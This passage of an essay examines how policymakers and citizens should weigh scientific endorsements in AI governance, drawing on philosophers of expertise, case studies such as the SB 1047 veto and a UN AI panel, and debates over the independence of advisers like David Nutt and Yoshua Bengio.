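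Experts don't have to be wholly independent for their agreement to add evidence. They only have to be more likely to agree with a colleague who is right than with one who is wrong, which is true of anyone who examines the colleague's reasons first. The 400 signatories of the October 2026 letter on containment therefore provide much stronger evidence than one scientist would and much weaker evidence than 400 independent ones would, but outsiders can't tell where in that range it falls.

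To show how interests can bias research, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. He thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because the colleagues a layperson would consult share it too. For instance, researchers may exaggerate their results to attract money. In AI, this could lead to exaggeration of both benefits and dangers, since people raise money by citing either.

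Track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. Today only astronomers can check a forecast of an eclipse in a given town in 2130, but anyone in the town on that day will be able to check it. Anyone can now check Hinton's remark about radiologists too. Nobody could check a prediction of human extinction afterwards, but people who make such predictions usually make smaller ones as well. A sceptical voter could ask Hinton and LeCun what they expect AI systems to do by next year, and check their answers then.

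Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, is more hopeful than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that technical policies can be democratically legitimate as long as citizens can judge whether trustworthy experts agree, and she offers four criteria for making that judgment.

- Expertise. Anderson ranks people from the layperson up to scientists who publish in the field, then those whose work their colleagues build on, and finally leaders who have won its major prizes. A scientist with a doctorate in a distant field ranks low.
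- Honesty. Warning signs include conflicts of interest, plagiarism and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.
- Responsibility towards evidence. Irresponsible experts avoid peer review, refuse to share data, or repeat a claim after a rebuttal without answering it.
- Consensus. Laypeople should look for surveys, reviews and statements by scientific academies.

Frederick Seitz would do badly on this test, because his field was solid-state physics and his petition came with a manuscript that no journal had reviewed. Anderson tried the criteria on global warming and found them "easy for anyone of ordinary education with access to the Web". Yet in polls, many Americans disagreed with climate scientists. She attributes this partly to misleading news reports and to people hearing mostly from their own side, so people may not use even an easy test. The test is also harder than she suggests, because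 spotting plagiarism or judging a literature review takes training that schools don't give.

AI is a harder case than climate, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all at the top of Anderson's ranking and still disagree. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement where there is no consensus. A citizen can do that, but a legislator can't, because voting against a bill or postponing it is also a decision.

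### Lafont's objection to blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to blind deference in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020). She calls deference blind when people have no reason to expect that the person they defer to will decide as they themselves would after thinking it over with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin.

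However good the experts are, Lafont counts a citizen's deference as blind if she defers because they are likely to be right but has no idea whether their values resemble hers. Ignorance of the facts does not make deference blind, so someone who knows nothing about interest rates can sensibly leave them to officials who share her aims.

Lafont argues that people cannot adopt a conclusion as their own without knowing the reasons for it: "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own." Someone who accepts gene editing of human embryos only because the majority does, for example, doesn't know whether it is acceptable because it is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the harm, and the two reasons commit her to different views on other questions. Similarly, a voter who supported SB 1047 only because Hinton did could not tell whether she should also support licences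 for AI companies.

Lafont (2020) argues in *A militant defence of democracy* that scientists may advise but have no right to impose their preferences, because officials choose them for their knowledge, whereas voters choose politicians for their values. During the pandemic, epidemiologists and economists could explain which hard choices were coming, but it was up to citizens to decide which risks were worth taking.

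The best reply is that deference on technical matters is not blind. *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* makes this point about climate engineering and protection against extreme weather, where people can justify deferring because the experts know more. Lafont can accept that as long as someone other than the experts has settled the aims. Christiano (2020) questioned her account of self-government in *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, and she answered in *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* that avoiding blind deference is only a minimal condition for self-government.

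Lafont and Christiano disagree less than they seem to. Both would let a citizen rely on an expert whose aims she knows and shares, which Christiano calls solidarity. Fame doesn't show what an expert's aims are, so a reader has to look at Bengio's arguments rather than his prize to learn how he weighs safety against growth.

### Values inside the facts

Aims and means also cannot be cleanly separated within the science. Lacey (2018), in *How Trustworthy and Authoritative Is Scientific Input into Public Policy Deliberations?*, points out that ethical and social values affect which risks scientists investigate and how much evidence they require before accepting a claim. Newsom and Bengio differed over how much evidence a law like SB 1047 needed, and computer science cannot settle that question. Two researchers may agree about every experiment so far, yet one may announce that there is no proof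 of catastrophic risk and the other that nobody can rule it out.

Eminence makes these judgements harder to see, because people who know they cannot challenge a laureate's science may not notice when he moves on to something they could challenge. *The expertocratic shortcut*, a response to Lafont, argues that she overlooks another danger, that scientists may expect politicians to accept an agenda the scientists have set. Bengio's control over the scope of the International AI Safety Report gives him some power to set the agenda, although he uses it openly.

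Scientists can address much of this worry by reporting how probable they think a danger is, and why, and leaving elected officials to decide what probability is too high. That does not help with the choice of subjects, since a minister can hardly ask about a risk that nobody has studied. Including more people in choosing an inquiry's questions would help more. Scientists can also argue for their values as citizens, provided they say that they are doing so, though Elliott and colleagues found that people often trusted a scientist less after he stated his values.

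### Five questions to ask of an endorsement

These arguments suggest some questions that a reader can put to any endorsement, and mostly answer without a science degree.

1. Did it come before or after the decision? Advice that arrives afterwards can justify a decision but cannot have informed it.
2. Did the scientist give reasons that others can check? Otherwise the only choice is whether to defer.
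3. Does the scientist's expertise cover the claim, including any judgement about how much risk to accept?
4. Did the decision makers hear experts who disagreed?
5. Did anything in the policy change?

The last question is the hardest for outsiders to answer because officials negotiate in private. Boswell suggests three signs that distinguish instrumental use of research from the two kinds of symbolic use.

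| Sign | Instrumental use | Legitimizing use | Substantiating use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the research covers | Problems the organisation has to solve | Subjects loosely tied to its goals | Points that opponents dispute |
| Contact between decision makers and researchers | Close, with keen interest in the findings | Slight | Some, mainly over findings that help |
| Publicity | Officials have no particular interest in it | Wide | Selective, aimed at the people who matter |

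Boswell adds elsewhere that officials who want legitimacy stress the researchers' authority and independence, while officials defending a position stress the findings. This difference is often visible in press releases. She devised these signs for research that organisations commission or collect, so they fit a single scientist's quotation less well.

### The questions applied to six cases

A question mark in the table means that the answer is doubtful.

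| Case | Before the decision? | Checkable reasons? | Expertise covers the claim? | Dissenters heard? | Policy changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 veto: three experts quoted | No | No | Partly? | Yes? | No |
| SB 53: the working group's report and joint statement | Report yes, statement no | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes? |
| Canada's strategy: three "godfathers" named | No | No | No | Partly? | No? |
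| UN panel: its preliminary report | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly? | Not yet? |
| 1945 Scientific Panel | Partly | No | No | Partly? | No |
| Hydroxychloroquine: Raoult's study | Yes | Yes | Partly? | No? | Yes? |

The three quotations came out with the veto and contained no argument about the bill, so it is hard to say which claim the experts' knowledge had to cover. Newsom probably heard the other side, though only he knows how seriously he took it. By Boswell's signs, this is legitimizing use, because the release widely publicized the experts' standing but barely mentioned their findings.

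The working group did better with SB 53. Its report came before the Assembly's main amendments and gave reasons anyone can check, although the joint statement appeared only when the bill was signed. The scholars had no special authority on how much risk Californians should accept, and readers can't tell whose objections to the draft prevailed. It is doubtful that the report changed policy, but only because SB 1047 had already contained many of the same duties. Committee staff matched amendments to the group's recommendations, which is a sign of instrumental use, while Wiener's office publicized the match to win support for the bill.

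Canadian officials cited only the three men's discoveries, which had no bearing on the spending plans and contained no advice that anyone could date or check. The government consulted widely, but it is unclear how much it listened to critics. Any influence Bengio had did not come from the paragraph praising him, and it is unknown whether his private advice changed anything, which is the reason for the doubt in the last column.

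The UN panel reported before governments held their first dialogue. Readers can check most of its reasons, apart from company figures. Its members' expertise covers most of its findings, though not Ressa's view that the risks were too high. Without records of its meetings, it is uncertain how much dissent the panel heard. Its report may have widened the agenda in Geneva, but no one can credit it with more than that so far. Readers can infer little from the report's publicity, because publishing is the panel's job.

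The four physicists of 1945 answered after Stimson's committee had recommended using the bomb but before Truman used it. They answered in secret and gave few reasons, on a question in which they claimed no special competence. They mentioned that colleagues disagreed, but Stimson probably never read those colleagues' report, and the plan did not change. Secrecy would normally suggest instrumental use on Boswell's scheme, but here it reflected wartime rules, and Stimson publicized the advice widely once he needed it.

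Raoult's study gets some of the best answers in the table, but the policy was scientifically the worst of the six. The study came before the decisions, and its flaws were easy to see. Raoult was an expert on microbes, but judging whether a drug helps patients also takes skill in running trials. Regulators probably heard from few critics in the days they took to decide, and the study was one of several things that could have influenced them. The answers therefore cannot be added up into a score. The fifth question distinguishes endorsements that influenced a decision from those that only made it look better supported, and real influence can be bad. Checkable reasons protect people only if someone checks them before the decision, or if officials act in a way that tests the claim, as Britain did with its trial.

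### Should a conference speak for the field?

Politicians can choose a laureate whose views suit them partly because nobody can tell them what AI researchers as a whole think. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference, should find out. He thinks researchers and companies already produce evidence and the Safety Report summarises it, but no organisation helps scientists agree on what that evidence means for policy.

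Bommasani chose NeurIPS for its size and reputation. More than 16,000 people from many countries and branches of AI attended in person in 2024. He thinks the international summits are too political for the job and that the Safety Report's team already has enough to do. He proposes three cheap trials: a standing group that works all year, a track for papers that survey scientists' opinions or reconcile conflicting results, and debates at the conference with surveys before and after.

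He would start with narrow questions, such as which tests of AI models deserve trust, what they cost, and whether a law should define the models it covers by computing power. Commenters on California's draft report had also disagreed about that last question. Legislators would still decide how heavy a burden to put on companies, a division of labour close to Christiano's.

Some people think a conference should stick to science. Bommasani replies that peer review already builds consensus, that NeurIPS accepts papers on policy and that its scope has been growing since 1987. This is only partly convincing, because accepting a paper on regulation is very different from telling a legislature what the field believes. *Nature* lost the trust of many Trump supporters by taking a side in a presidential election, although how to test AI models is a much less divisive question.

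The other objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC, and that people divided on a large question can often agree on a smaller one, such as the need for better measurements. This is a good reply for the topics he picks, but a weaker one for the danger that worries Hinton most. Bommasani concedes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, and that a search for consensus may play down extreme possibilities, a criticism scholars have made of the IPCC.

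Money is a more serious problem than Bommasani allows. NeurIPS depends on AI companies for funding, many of its attendees and some of its leaders. He thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest among paper reviewers. But stepping aside, as a reviewer can from one paper, is not possible for a field that works largely for a few companies when the question is how to regulate them. Goldman describes this kind of bias, which a whole discipline may share.

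He wrote the proposal before the UN panel existed, and in a footnote he doubted that the panel would survive President Trump's hostility. The panel has since published a report, so the gap he describes is now smaller. But its 40 members speak only for themselves, and no one knows what share of AI researchers would agree with them.

The surveys are therefore the most useful part of his plan. Language-processing researchers surveyed their colleagues in 2022 about industry influence and advanced AI, so it can be done. If NeurIPS drew a random sample, asked people in private before any debate, and published how many declined to answer, a legislator would learn what share of researchers held each view, which she can't learn from an open letter. Asking before the debate would also mean that fewer people repeated what Hinton or LeCun had just said on stage. The organisers would have to report answers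 by field and employer, so that readers could see whether people paid by AI companies answered differently.

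## How can an adviser stay independent of the government being advised?

A legislator could learn what AI researchers think from a survey, but ministers will still appoint their own advisers and can dismiss them. On 30 October 2009 the British Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt, the chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Nutt headed a unit at the University of Bristol that studied how drugs affect the mind.

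### The dismissal of David Nutt

That week Nutt had told an audience at King's College London that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). He also thought that cannabis, ecstasy and LSD did less harm than alcohol and tobacco, according to *Sacked* (Laurance, 2009). He had compared the risks of taking ecstasy with those of riding a horse. Johnson's predecessor, Jacqui Smith, had already reprimanded him for his remarks.

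Johnson gave two conflicting reasons for sacking Nutt. He said he had "lost confidence" in Nutt's ability to give impartial advice. He also told Nutt that the government's messages on drugs had to be clear and that an adviser should do nothing to undermine public understanding, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*. An adviser who has to protect the government's message can't be impartial, because he must keep quiet whenever the evidence contradicts it.

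Johnson made a better argument in a letter to the *Guardian*. He called the horse-riding comparison "a political rather than a scientific point", because few children in his constituency were in danger of falling off a horse, while thousands were at risk of addiction. The comparison was scientific, and Nutt was well qualified to make it. But the total harm a drug does also depends on how many people take it, and a minister can reasonably worry that a softer message would raise that number. Johnson could have made this argument in public without dismissing Nutt.

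Two members of the council, Les King and Marion Walker, resigned that weekend. Johnson then met the remaining 28 to reassure them, but Simon Campbell, Ian Ragan and John Marsden resigned the same day (Cannabis NI names all five). Johnson told MPs that advisers had a duty to accept "that politicians make the final decision", according to *Scientific advisors lash out at the government*. Politicians do make the final decision, but a lecture by an adviser doesn't change that. The government also ordered an inquiry into how the council worked, as Corbyn reported the next week in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*.

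### What each side promised

The dispute led to the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), a short set of rules for ministers and their independent advisers.

| | Ministers and departments | Independent advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Explain them in public, especially when they go against the advice, and represent the evidence accurately | Accept that science is only part of what ministers must consider |
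| Speaking out | Leave advisers free to publish research, talk to the media and discuss their advice, even when it contradicts policy | Make clear in what capacity they are speaking, and respect confidentiality |
| Publication | Do not criticise or reject advice before its publication | Choose when to publish, after discussing it with the government |
| Disagreement | Normally meet a committee's chair before rejecting its advice | Take complaints to the department's chief scientific adviser |
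| Trust | Do not act to undermine mutual trust | The same |

The last row caused the most trouble. Officials dropped a phrase in the draft about the two sides working "together to reach a shared position" (Times Higher Education, *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists*, 2010). They kept the clause on mutual trust although eminent academics protested (Corbyn, *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*, 2010). The academics were right to worry. The freedom to contradict policy covers Nutt's lecture, but a minister who has "lost confidence" in an adviser is saying that trust has gone. Johnson could have dismissed Nutt and claimed to be following these rules.

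Nobody outside the government enforces the rules. The most serious complaints go to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and the science minister. The House of Commons science committee had asked for the rules to become part of the Ministerial Code, which sets standards of conduct for ministers (UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009)). Lord Drayson, the science minister, said only that they were "now Government policy", according to Wired-Gov. The rules also don't cover scientists the government employs, such as departmental chief scientific advisers.

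Covid-19 was a hard test of the rules, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) took in evidence. Under the *Principles*, advice should be public unless there is an overriding reason, "such as national security or the facilitation of a crime". An epidemic is neither, though "such as" allows for other reasons. Officials withheld SAGE's minutes for weeks, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, rejected the circuit breaker before the advice was public, which ministers should not do under the rules. This year the government promised to weigh "public opinion" before publishing advice, a consideration that was not among the reasons for secrecy it gave in 2010.

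The clause that would protect another adviser from being dismissed as David Nutt was is harder to test, because advisers who decide to keep quiet leave no record, and a minister can get rid of a critic by waiting until the appointment ends.

### Six safeguards

Publishing the full advice protects a scientist from a minister who quotes only part of it. Stimson could leave out the 1945 panel's first recommendation because nobody else had the text. Timing matters as much as publication. The Pentagon released the panel report that contradicted John Foster only after the Senate had voted. The UN's AI panel handled timing well because every government received its report on the morning it became public, so no sponsor had weeks to review it alone. But publication can also help angry people identify advisers and threaten them, as SAGE's members found.

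A written right to disagree in public protects advisers from losing their posts for doing so. Richard Garwin disagreed publicly without one, but most advisers in his position stayed silent. The UN panel members' promise to take no instructions protects them from orders but does not give them a right to speak. They also have no formal way to publish their disagreements with one another.

Fixed terms would have helped Nutt more if ministers could not cut them short. The UN General Assembly (2025) appointed its AI experts for three years. A term protects advisers least near its end, when those who hope for another have a reason to please whoever grants it. Non-renewable terms would remove that reason, but the panel would lose its experienced members. No term protects advisers if the government abolishes the committee, as Nixon did.

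Pooled funding means donors pay into a common pot, so none can tie its money to a particular finding. Tucker and colleagues want this for the UN panel in place of earmarked national donations. The UN's regular budget is already pooled, but governments often pay late or only in part, as Secretary-General Guterres complained at the launch of the panel's report. The panel instead depends on voluntary donations, and its secretariat acknowledges that it could not have done its work without them. British advisory committees get their money from the departments they advise, which should respect the committees' independence, according to the UK government's *Code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* (2021). Pooling would prevent one donor from threatening to leave, but a general loss of interest among donors would do just as much harm.

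The staff who organise a panel's meetings and edit its drafts can also influence it. The worst case in this history is probably from 1989, when White House budget officials rewrote parts of James Hansen's testimony. Guterres told the UN panel's first meeting that its work would be independent of every institution, "including the United Nations", and then introduced the official who would coordinate its secretariat, Amandeep Singh Gill (UN). Gill also runs the UN's digital office, which has its own policies to promote. Governments had wanted UN staff to handle only administration and logistics, according to Oweke, because UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and sometimes give advice that serves their own interests.

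The arrangement falls somewhat short of that. The secretariat also offers "other substantive support" if the panel asks for it, according to the United Nations. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies that work on AI themselves, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The editors' duty to answer to the panel on content does offer protection. But Gill called the realities in the report "impossible to set aside" in the press release, and a coordinator with no policy role would have had no reason to comment.

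The safeguard advisers most often lack is control over how they are quoted. The *Principles* require ministers to represent the evidence accurately when they explain a decision, but Newsom's office broke no such rule when it printed three accurate quotations beside a veto they did not mention. An adviser could ask to see the whole announcement, not just her own sentence, before allowing her words to be used. She could also include a sentence such as "I have taken no position on the bill" in the quotation, so that a press officer would have to cut it deliberately. Chayes and Cuéllar could have prevented most of the confusion in 2024 with that sentence. Someone misquoted without warning can still correct the record in public, as Wolfgang Panofsky did in 1969.

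### Three ways to declare an interest

None of these protections helps if the adviser has a private interest in one answer. Tucker and colleagues compare how three international bodies handle such interests. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of its meetings and reports. The IPCC's experts declare theirs in confidence to a standing committee.

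The IPCC's method is easiest for the experts, who can be frank about family shareholdings or a job they are applying for. It works if the committee is strict, but outsiders can't check whether it is. Disclosure before a meeting lets people object while there is still time to replace someone, but it tells them little about interests that arise later. A database lets anyone check at any time, including hostile journalists. It probably deters some good people from serving, and the experiments with the invented Dr Spence suggest that readers may rate a scientist lower for disclosing interests.

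The UN panel's confidential declarations are closest to the IPCC's system, though Tucker and colleagues are still asking for a standing committee to review them. They are right to recommend the database, for a reason they don't give. AI resembles medicines more than it resembles the climate, because drug regulators' experts and people who write about frontier AI both judge named products from a few companies that may also pay them. Secrecy doesn't keep such interests hidden for long anyway. Ahmed published his investigation of the panel's ties to AI funders less than three months after the report came out.

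A database would also show connections that no single form reveals. Germany, for example, both donates to the panel and backs Bengio's LawZero. Both facts are public, and there is no sign that either affected the report's content, but readers have to find them in different places and connect them.

### Leaving the company, or staying

Companies, like governments, can make the scientists they employ cautious. Geoffrey Hinton worked on machine learning at Google for a decade, according to Fortune (2024), and left in the spring of 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He then explained publicly that he had left so that he could talk without considering the effect on Google, not to criticise the company, which he thought had behaved responsibly.

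Hinton's job at Google could plausibly have affected what he said without anyone censoring him, because an employee who is fond of his colleagues will censor himself to some extent. Leaving removed that pressure and made him more convincing to people who distrust technology companies. But he also lost his inside view of what Google was building, and such knowledge goes out of date within months. Leaving was easier for him, at 75 and with a Turing Award, than it would be for a 30-year-old researcher with a mortgage, who would give up much more and reach a much smaller audience.

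Most experts with industry ties keep them. Five members of the UN's AI panel work for large companies, and the UN's short biographies list at least five more who founded or run smaller firms. Another member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a Chinese laboratory. These members together make up more than a quarter of the panel.

Some of these ties limit an adviser's independence more than others. Silvio Savarese is a professor at Stanford and chief scientist at Salesforce, so he could lose one post and keep the other. Someone whose only job is at Meta is more exposed, and Oweke notes that some of the big American firms have been accused of suppressing employees' unfavourable research. A founder may have no boss, but her savings may depend on the rules the panel's readers write. A sensible panel would let all of them explain how the technology works but not draft passages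 that would affect their company's share price. Company employees may be freer than the professors to say things a government dislikes, since ministers don't pay their salaries or fund their grants.

### May the chair of a neutral panel also campaign?

Bengio and Maria Ressa, the co-chairs of the UN panel, published a personal message in July at the same web address as the panel's report (UN, 2026). They wrote that the race for advantage was creating risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", and that AI "is becoming a weapon and a tool of domination", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. The panel's 40 members were more careful in their shared executive summary, writing that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture" (United Nations).

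The label might have been enough if the co-chairs had kept their own views separate from the panel's at the launch, but they didn't. Their message includes the sentence "Concentration of capability is becoming concentration of political power." According to the UN transcript, Ressa repeated this to reporters nearly word for word and called it "the report's framing". She did say she was speaking "not as a panel chair" when she said that journalists should take the matter to the public if governments failed to act. A listener would have needed to follow closely to know which role she was speaking in. The ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, also identifies Bengio as co-chair when it quotes him calling for "a coordinated international and democratic approach".

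Bengio's signatures raise the same problem over a longer period. In 2023 he signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, where the Center for AI Safety lists him second, after Hinton. Britain then chose him to lead the International AI Safety Report. While his team was preparing the second edition, he signed the superintelligence statement, which has more than 850 signatories according to Digital Watch. He and Ressa also appear on a declaration, published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, that rejects the claim that governments should leave AI unregulated.

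His clearest switch from adviser to advocate came this year. At the July launch he declined, as the panel's mandate required, to say whether an international body should analyse models before release. In October he signed the containment letter, which asked for an international body with a different job. A diplomat who heard the July answer could now guess the opinion he had withheld.

One argument for making a chair choose between chairing and campaigning is that people who dislike the letters can discount the report if they ignore his claim to speak only as a citizen, as some of Messling's climate experts found audiences did. A critic in Tech Policy Press has already interpreted the report in light of Bengio's advocacy. The experiment on *Nature* suggested that a panel known for neutrality has more trust to lose this way. Another concern is fairness to colleagues, since the other 38 members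 had no part in a message released alongside their work, and some of them may think "weapon" is the wrong word. Finally, a chair has unusual influence over what a panel studies, and campaigning gives him a stake in its conclusions.

Bengio replies that he does separate the roles, and that the system works because of this separation. He told reporters that he and Ressa were both active in policy discussions outside the UN, as scientists should be. He had said something similar when the Safety Report came out in February: "The ball is in policymakers' hands" (Bengio). If a panel may not recommend policy, somebody who understands the evidence has to do so elsewhere.

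Supporters of open advocacy can also argue that Bengio had opinions before he became a chair, and that a rule of silence would only hide them, pushing him towards what Pielke calls stealth advocacy. Readers who know what he wants can look for its influence in the text, which they are unlikely to do if told that the chair is neutral. Governments knew about the 2023 letters when they chose him. A strict rule would also limit the choice of chair to people who have never said anything about the most disputed subject in their field and company employees whose contracts keep them quiet. Some campaigners think even the present arrangement is too timid. The Manushya Foundation complained that the UN report "reeks of neutrality" while a handful of billionaires own the technology.

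On balance, the letters seem defensible, but the placement of the co-chairs' message does not. Signing someone else's letter under a university title does not affect the panel's text. Publishing a message on the panel's own web page, even one labelled "personal", gives it the authority of 38 people who did not write it. The co-chairs could have published the same words in a newspaper a week later and lost very little.

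Staying independent is harder when the panel is assessing a proposal that its chair has endorsed. A chair who has signed a call for an international containment body should not edit the passage on whether such bodies work. The UN panel could arrange this easily, because its rules allow up to three vice-chairs. The members could give one of those posts to a scientist who thinks the letters are wrong, and let that person have the final say on the passages where Bengio has already taken a side.
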